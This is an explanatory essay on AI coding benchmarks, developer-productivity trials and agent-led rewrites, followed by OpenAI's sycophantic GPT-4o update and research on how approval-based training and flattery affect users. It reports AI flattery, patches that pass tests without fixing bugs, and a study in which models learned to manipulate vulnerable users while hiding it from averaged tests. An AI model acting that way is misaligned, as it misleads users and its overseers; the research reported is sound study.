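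OpenAI published examples that outsiders can check, and it withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro after scores on it had risen very fast. Both are reasons to doubt that OpenAI was acting selfishly, as a company might when it abandons a test on which its progress has stalled.

### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers of open source projects review proposed changes and decide which to merge into the project's code. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers to judge AI patches as they would any others. They came from three SWE-bench projects: scikit-learn (a machine learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's tasks. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR also included 47 human-written patches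 that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers which were which.

The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, although a maintainer had accepted each one years before. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' approval rate was still 24 percentage points below their benchmark score on average, compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

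Many of the rejected patches had poor code quality, such as being long-winded or breaking the project's conventions. Others damaged another part of the program, or failed to fix the reported bug properly despite passing the tests. A firm that wants a throwaway script might not care about style, but it would care about an unfixed bug. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more patches approved than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests without fixing the bug. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

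METR made approval easier by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally ask a contributor to supply. But it also gave each model only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually see the maintainers' comments and revise the patch. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the one-half figure may not hold for the agents on sale at the end of 2026. Approval seemed to be rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but most of that difference disappeared when METR counted only the leading model of each period.

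METR was in effect checking the benchmark's construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Scores on different tests of the same ability, such as mathematical reasoning, should rise and fall together, and the pattern of scores should distinguish that ability from others. METR instead compared test results with the real decision they are supposed to predict.

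In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 31.2% of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 46.6% offered no evidence that the benchmark was valid.

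Reusing questions can also unintentionally narrow what a benchmark tests. The AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and Bean and colleagues point out that a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Their review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it describes academic practice better than it describes the figures in a product launch. SWE-bench is one of the better tests by the review's standards, because its tasks come from real work.

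### Whether developers get faster

A maintainer's approval of a patch does not show that AI saved anyone time. Developers may spend longer checking an acceptable patch than they would have spent writing the fix themselves, and a rejected patch may still give them a useful start. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI saves developers time. Sixteen experienced open source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

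The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (margin of error 2% to 39%), but afterwards the developers believed it had saved them 20% of their time. The leading models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. METR suggests that the gap between test results and maintainers' approval makes the slowdown a little less surprising.

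That result applies to the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and METR (2026) reported the results in February. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

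METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would ban AI for half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take a person twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while they waited for one, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speed-up has grown.

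*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns against posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% gain. A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, produced estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the context, though one calculation was deliberately skewed towards high values to explore what effects the missing tasks might have hidden.

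The developers turned down paid work rather than give up AI, which reveals a strong preference for using it. That preference doesn't show how much time AI saves them, because the developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed by about 39 percentage points. Developers may also value AI for making work less tiring, which timing their work would not measure.

### Rewriting whole programs with agents

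During 2026, agents also finished jobs much larger than any SWE-bench task. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May, its creator used AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 64 copies of Claude working at a time. For each piece of work, one copy wrote code and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong.

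The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. That estimate may be optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years because colleagues keep adding features to the old version.

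GitHub did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reports that the result was 800,000 lines of Rust and says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, questions headlines that credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of tokens. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, lists further rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, some still under way.

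These cases are good evidence that high coding scores reflect a real ability. Nobody had written Bun in Rust before, so the agents could not have memorised the answer, and people now depend on the result. Sumner reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June. Willison (2026) supports this, having found the version number of a then-unreleased Bun in a copy of Claude Code.

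The rewrites also had an advantage most software work lacks. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and Bun came with tests that make more than a million checks, so the agents could keep trying until every test passed. A company that wants a new booking system has no such reference, and much of the work is finding out what the staff and customers need.

Sumner lists 19 faults that the rewrite introduced despite passing every test, all since fixed. One came from a line that checked for an error and also did necessary work. In Zig that line ran in every version of the program, but Rust drops such checks from the version that users get, so a feature for reloading web pages failed for users but still worked in the developers' version.

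Users did see some benefits. A test that repeated the same build 2,000 times needed 609 megabytes of memory instead of 6,745, and common tasks ran 2% to 5% faster, although some of these improvements came from the team's later work. Nobody yet knows whether the new code will be cheaper to maintain.

The sources are not independent either. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, who used one of Anthropic's models before its public release. GitHub sells Copilot. Companies are also less likely to publicise a rewrite that failed, so readers cannot tell from the published successes how often rewrites work.

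### One success and sixteen in a row

In 2026, AI systems also helped to settle famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, with proofs that a computer could check. Yet the leading models still sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) explains this contrast by distinguishing a model's ceiling, the best it can do, from its floor, what it does every time.

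Their benchmark has 544 short puzzles that most people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four. The puzzles in a family differ only in details such as names or layout. They gave each puzzle to a model six times and used the number of correct answers, c, to estimate two chances:

- At least one of four tries is right: 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)
- All four tries are right: C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. A model that answers a puzzle correctly in five of six tries scores 83% on a single try. If four of those six tries are drawn at random, the chance that at least one is correct is 100%, but the chance that all four are correct is only 5/15, or 33%. The floor score for a family is the product of the chances of four correct answers on each of its four puzzles, which is the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

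| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than seven points apart on a single try but 29 points apart on the floor score. A buyer who saw only the usual single-try score would greatly underestimate the gap between them on work that has to be right every time.

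Kelly and colleagues conclude that the top models rarely fail for lack of ability, but their figures make this less certain. On average, about half of the shortfall came from puzzles that a model got wrong all six times, and solving a similar puzzle does not show that the model could have solved the one it missed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, four tries at the same puzzle instead of one raised the chance of a right answer only from 97.8% to 97.9%.

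The puzzles also exaggerate how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only puzzles that at least one model had already failed. People got 90.8% of the original puzzles right on a single try, but they weren't tested 16 times. None of the puzzles involves repairing software, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. On text alone, the nine best models got all 16 right in 83% to 97% of puzzle families.

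The distinction between succeeding eventually and succeeding every time still applies to coding agents. Bun's agents could fail many times in private because they could keep trying until the tests passed. An agent that changes a payroll system overnight, unsupervised, has to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues cite research showing that agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

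### What a buyer can infer from a score

A large difference between two agents on the same coding benchmark probably reflects a real difference in ability. The rise from 23% to 80% on SWE-Bench Pro is too big for its broken tasks to explain, and it came in the same year as the large rewrites. A difference of two or three points means little when a sixth or more of the tasks may be faulty. Leaked answers and selective reporting make such small differences even less reliable.

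The score itself is not the share of a buyer's own work that an agent can take over. Suppose a programmer needs T minutes to fix a typical bug, or R minutes to brief an agent and check its patch. If a share m of the patches are good enough to use, and the programmer starts again whenever one is not, the average time per bug with the agent is

R + (1 − m)T

This is less than T only when m is greater than R/T. If an agent scores 80% and half of its passing patches are acceptable, as in METR's review, m is 40%. If a bug takes 60 minutes to fix by hand, and briefing the agent and checking its patch take 15 minutes, the agent brings the average down to 51 minutes. If briefing and checking take 40 minutes, because the program is complicated or the patch is hard to read, the average rises to 76 minutes. The calculation also assumes that the programmer catches every bad patch, and a missed one could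 do far more harm.

A buyer can estimate m and R, which the benchmark does not supply, by giving the agent bugs that the company has already fixed in its private code. The programmers who maintain that code would review the agent's patches alongside their colleagues' without knowing who wrote each one. If they accepted 12 of the agent's 20 patches, its true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%, so a buyer choosing between two good agents would need a longer trial.

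## Training chatbots on user approval

The maker of a chatbot has no correct answers to check against in most conversations, such as those about a job offer or a quarrel with a sister, whereas a company buying a coding agent can compare its patches with its own programmers' repairs. The chatbot's maker can instead ask users whether they liked an answer and train the model to give more answers like the ones they liked. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. The episode is unusually well documented because both the company and its staff have described what happened.

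### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, after pretraining and fine-tuning, the company trains its chatbot by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The chatbot's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight it gives each one.

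The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of users' past conversations and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had good reason to try this, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it later concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

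Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests with a small number of users, and a version that staff called HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, though the article gives no figure for the increase.

HH did worse in a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some expert testers found the model slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic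 had developed one in 2022. The update had good test scores, and OpenAI launched it despite a few people's negative impressions.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the previous version, called GG, was also too flattering. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

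The A/B test may still have accurately measured what users liked. The users who complained were the most vocal, not a random sample, and OpenAI has not published evidence that most users disliked HH. A user who enjoys flattery could prefer HH's answers and return the next day without being any better off. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help only with flattery that users eventually tire of.

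### How another reward can change the winning answer

A small example shows how an extra reward signal can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose a user asks about the cereal cafe, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main reward signal scores the candid answer at 0.8 and the flattering one at 0.6. A second signal, which predicts thumbs-up clicks, scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the second signal, the total reward is

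(1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs-up score

| Weight on thumbs-up, w | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The candid answer wins as long as w is below one third. Above that, the flattering answer wins, even if nobody has decided that flattery is good and the main signal's scores for the two answers do not change.

OpenAI also said that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose that w is 0.2, so the candid answer leads by 0.08, and that three planned changes would each cut its lead by 0.03. Engineers who test each change separately will find the candid answer still ahead by 0.05, but combining all three puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.01.

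Training can turn a small lead in reward into a large change in behaviour. In a standard version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, training raises the average reward but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The odds of a flattering answer then become

old odds × e^(g/β)

Here g is how much more reward the flattering answer earns than the alternative, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the model flatters 20% of the time at first (odds of 0.25) and β is 0.02. If w is 0.4, g is 0.04, and training raises the odds to about 1.85, so the model flatters 65% of the time. If w is 0.2, g is −0.08, and the same training reduces flattery to less than 1% of the time.

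In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that training pushes a model towards agreement if, among its answers before training, those that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than those that don't. The direction of the change depends on the covariance between endorsement and reward, which is p(1 − p) times the gap between the two averages, where p is the share of answers that endorse the user's belief. In their computational experiments, positive gaps were common, and the model's behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

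Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty on agreement. In the cafe example, subtracting 0.04 from the reward for the flattering answer would keep flattery at 20%. A company would find this harder in practice, because it would need to tell flattery apart from deserved agreement, such as confirming that a user's correct sum is right.

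### Local user preference optimization

OpenAI had been learning from users' choices since well before April 2025. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and had also increased the number of people using ChatGPT each day. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump.

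*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a fuller text of the article reposted by Low (2025), reports that OpenAI showed ChatGPT users two answers and asked which was better, millions of times a day. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal and called the approach LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". A choice between two answers gives a company more information than a single thumbs-up because the user can compare them, but both still record the user's first impression.

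Before GPT-4o's release, versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on ChatGPT users' choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But an anonymous version that OpenAI entered on LM Arena (now Arena) did far better than staff expected. Arena's voters, like ChatGPT users, go by first impressions, so a model trained on those users' choices was likely to do well there whether or not it had become more useful.

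The "wow" bump is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from one unnamed person, with no figure, and the article describes no experiment that separates LUPO's effect from everything else that brought people to ChatGPT. The four employees' account of HH is better evidence that training on approval can raise return visits, because HH was A/B tested. But HH also differed from the earlier version in other ways, including its memory.

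Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on user signals could make the model unsafe, and academic researchers had already shown one way this could happen. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. An A/B test that averages results over all users could easily miss this manipulation.

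### Where the flattery comes from

Training on user approval cannot fully explain sycophancy, because models flatter people before they are trained on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each training stage. The tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, how often it sided with the user's stated opinions, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice. The table shows the average scores for the three models, where higher scores mean more sycophancy.

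| Test | Before fine-tuning | After learning from example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Siding with the user's opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

The largest increase in sycophancy came when the models learned to imitate example answers. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity associated with sycophancy inside each model and measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. In all three models, the four datasets that triggered it most were collections of example answers. The researchers argue that developers' choices of training data may be more to blame than users' preferences.

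*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used an AI grader to compare the answers people chose with the ones they rejected. In data from Chatbot Arena, the chosen answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points, with no difference in the rest. The gap was 10.6 points in a dataset of paid workers' choices and 1.5 points in a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

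Much of this preference was harmless, because people often chose agreement when the user was right, but Arena's voters were an exception. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or a personal relationship, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Arena's data and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in the five-country dataset. Of the three datasets, Arena's most resembles the choices that OpenAI collected, since ordinary users were judging answers to their own questions. The kind of data that LUPO used may therefore also favour agreement with invalid claims, although Arena's figures do not measure this directly.

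These findings are compatible with OpenAI's account of HH. The three open models are small research models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), not tuned on clicks from hundreds of millions of customers. GPT-4o was already somewhat sycophantic before the April update, as the complaints about GG suggest. Approval data seems to have added to a tendency that earlier training had produced, so a company that removed the thumbs-up signal would still have to deal with the sycophancy from earlier training.

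### From GPT-5 to the end of GPT-4o

After the rollback, OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and devoted more resources to addressing it. It promised to add tests for flattery to its launch checks and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable".

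According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the charity Common Sense Media found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o and better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But many users found GPT-5 cold, and they protested so strongly that Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days.

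In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared another "Code Orange", this time to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. He told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. Within the previous six months, the company had used the same alarm for a model that pleased people too much.

The pressure had grown by December, when Altman declared a "code red", as Google had done over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). In a memo, he put ChatGPT ahead of side projects such as the Sora video generator, which he wanted to pause for eight weeks. His first priority was to make "better use of user signals", for example to reach the top of LM Arena. He also called for more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations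 and stored facts about a user.

OpenAI says it has changed how it uses the method that failed in April, so that user feedback does not have too much influence on training, and that expert review and safety systems now balance that feedback. Altman reportedly believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now get the benefits. That may be true, since the cafe example shows that a modest weight on approval need not produce flattery. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI has not published how much weight it gives to approval.

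OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then 0.1% of users chose it each day, or about 100,000 people by the estimate in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some of them tried to recreate it on their own computers. The percentage probably understates how many people liked the model's manner, because after August 2025 only paying users could select it, and newer models offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

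### What flattering answers do to people

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only about four days, so it cannot account for most of these cases. Reports like these also cannot establish how many of the people would have become ill anyway, and that question is still disputed. Experiments can isolate the effect of sycophancy, but for ethical reasons they study milder harms.

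Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models would, and the others got one that disapproved. On a scale from 1 to 7, the people whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

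In their letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received the chatbot's approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had met with disapproval. A missing apology is not always a harm, because in a real conflict the participant may have been in the right. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Without that comparison, part of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite.

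In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. They made the neutral chatbot by removing approving language from its answers. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. At the end, people given the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those given the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

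These differences are small, and the sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effects may be weaker in ordinary use. The effects might also grow over months, but the three-week study was too short to measure this.

The best evidence against serious harm comes from an experiment by two economists, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, they gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each from a list of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or what a company would earn. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first spent a few minutes with a chatbot that was sycophantic by design or by default. If sycophancy pushes people further the way they already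 lean, those leaning in opposite directions should end up further apart.

The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the user's initial leaning, but it narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the gap would widen. The chatbot also made answers more accurate on questions with a correct answer. People apparently learned from the opposing arguments and the facts, even though the chatbot slanted them.

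When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to help participants feel confident in their leaning, however, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77% and almost all of the narrowing disappeared. This very sycophantic chatbot left people's decisions roughly where they would have been with no chatbot, so its users lost the benefit of advice but were not pushed to extremes. The tasks were also quite unlike a quarrel with a partner, since a person deciding how to invest $100 has little pride at stake and may listen more readily to the other side.

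Other experiments found a similar loss when people were trying to learn something. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with help from a chatbot. A popular chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident but brought them no closer to the rule. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with a more or a less sycophantic chatbot, and the less sycophantic one corrected more of their mistaken beliefs.

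Users can partly protect themselves if they know that a chatbot flatters. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly benefited more from its advice than less frequent users, perhaps because they had learned to discount its praise. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who reason perfectly from the evidence they see. Those who suspected flattery were much less likely than the others to become convinced of something false. But a sycophantic chatbot still misled them more often than one that made errors unrelated to what they believed.

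### Flattery in current models

Commercial models still tend to take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 of them on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder describes one post by someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

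Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages about decisions to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots as of September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. But sycophancy had not risen since 2024, and all 102 models were less sycophantic than the version the researchers had instructed to encourage people. If competition were steadily making models more flattering, the comparison should have shown some increase.

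A test that starts a new conversation for each message might miss flattery that depends on knowing the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 14 models and more than 3,000 messages from invented people. Most of the messages contained a false or doubtful claim. Putting a profile of the person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Even a past conversation with a different person raised it, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it.

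OpenAI said in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the default model introduced in May, GPT-5.5 Instant, draws on more of the information ChatGPT has about a user. By OpenAI's figures, the model also made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions about subjects such as medicine and law. A model could become more accurate on average and still agree too readily with the users it has the most information about.

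Sycophancy scores also depend heavily on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which the same user input produced quite different levels of sycophancy when phrased as a question instead of an assertion. Scores from different tests are therefore hard to compare, and a company could choose a wording that gives its own model a better score.

### Users who want warmth

The users who protested against the loss of GPT-4o had a reasonable argument. They knew both models and preferred the older one, and one told Altman to count users' bonds with it as a measure of success. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help some people, especially those who are neurodivergent or socially excluded, to practise social skills or keep track of their thoughts. A company that takes away such a chatbot for users' own good should have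 good evidence that it harms them.

Chatbots could give these users much of what they wanted without sycophancy. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied a chatbot's tone separately from whether it endorsed the user's behaviour. A warm, human style had no detectable effect on how far people thought they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends, whereas endorsement had a large effect on both. A chatbot can therefore be kind to users while telling them that they owe someone an apology.

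*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth training also made models more sycophantic. The instructions for producing warmer answers required keeping every factual detail the same, but also reassuring users and validating their feelings. A model that learns to validate feelings may go on to validate claims. Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether kindness makes criticism easier to accept and found no evidence that it does.

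People also seem to want some of the agreement itself. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than participants who chose another chatbot to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood is a real benefit, so choosing the sycophantic chatbot is not simply a mistake.

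People's preference for agreement has limits, however. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the very sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. This is consistent with a preference for agreement if people like a moderate amount and current models already provide about that much. A company that tuned its model purely for approval might then make it much less sycophantic than the very sycophantic chatbot, but the model would still agree as much as people enjoy, which could be more than is best for them.

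The argument from choice is weakest when users don't know what they are choosing. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. Someone who picks a friendly tone from a menu has not asked for bad advice, which can also affect people who made no choice, such as a sister who never gets an apology. Offering several personalities is a good way to give people warmth if the company checks that each one still tells users when they are wrong.

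## Time spent and return visits as signs of benefit

Return visits should be better evidence of benefit than first impressions. A user can click thumbs-up within seconds of reading a flattering answer, but she decides whether to come back a week later. By then she may have acted on the advice, for example by signing a lease, and will have some idea whether it was any good.

OpenAI relies on this argument in its aim of "healthy engagement", under which return visits count as a success but long sessions do not. It points out that ChatGPT's agent can book a doctor's appointment or summarise an inbox while the user is away from the app.

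Return visits are the strongest evidence of benefit when users can judge the results and could easily switch to a rival. A tenant who got a clear explanation of one lease has good reason to come back with the next. Return visits are weaker evidence when someone opens a chatbot every night out of habit.

### What users would want to be paid to stop

Economists can estimate how much people value a free product by asking how much they would have to be paid to go without it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The average and median value users place on a month of access can be estimated from how the share who accept rises with the offer.

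In March 2026, the average user would have needed to be paid $124.50 to give up AI tools for a month. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers worldwide spent only about $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025.

The median value that frequent users placed on AI was $36.90 a month higher than the median for otherwise similar infrequent users, and frequency of use predicted value better than anything else in the survey. This is the best evidence that usage figures track something users care about.

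Individual values varied widely around the average, however. The median was only about $11.40, so half of users would have given up AI for a month for less than that, while 12% refused even $500. A count of active users gives both groups the same weight. The count can also rise while the typical benefit falls. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates the estimate, puts the total value at $183 billion in July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, and the value per user fell slightly.

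The survey has two main weaknesses. Nobody had to go without AI, so people may have answered carelessly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also leave out harms such as addiction and loss of expertise. These harms could even raise the estimate, since someone who can no longer write a report without AI would want more money to give it up.

Social media gives a reason to take that problem seriously. Slides from ESCoE (2025), a British research centre for economic statistics, report that the median user in 2016 and 2017 wanted $37.76 a month to give up Facebook, in a study that gave people an incentive to answer honestly. Yet in experiments where people stopped using social media, they did not become less happy, and some became happier. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) try to explain how people could keep choosing something that does so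 little for them.

### A user with conflicting preferences

Their example is a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more, or may wish someone would take it away. A host who judges only by how much guests eat will refill it either way.

In their model, a user looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. Her impulsive side moves on to the next item whenever the last one was tempting enough. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as what she really wants. Her behaviour depends on four numbers:

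- v is the average value of an item while she still wants to be there.
- W is the value of what she could have done instead in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she still wants another.
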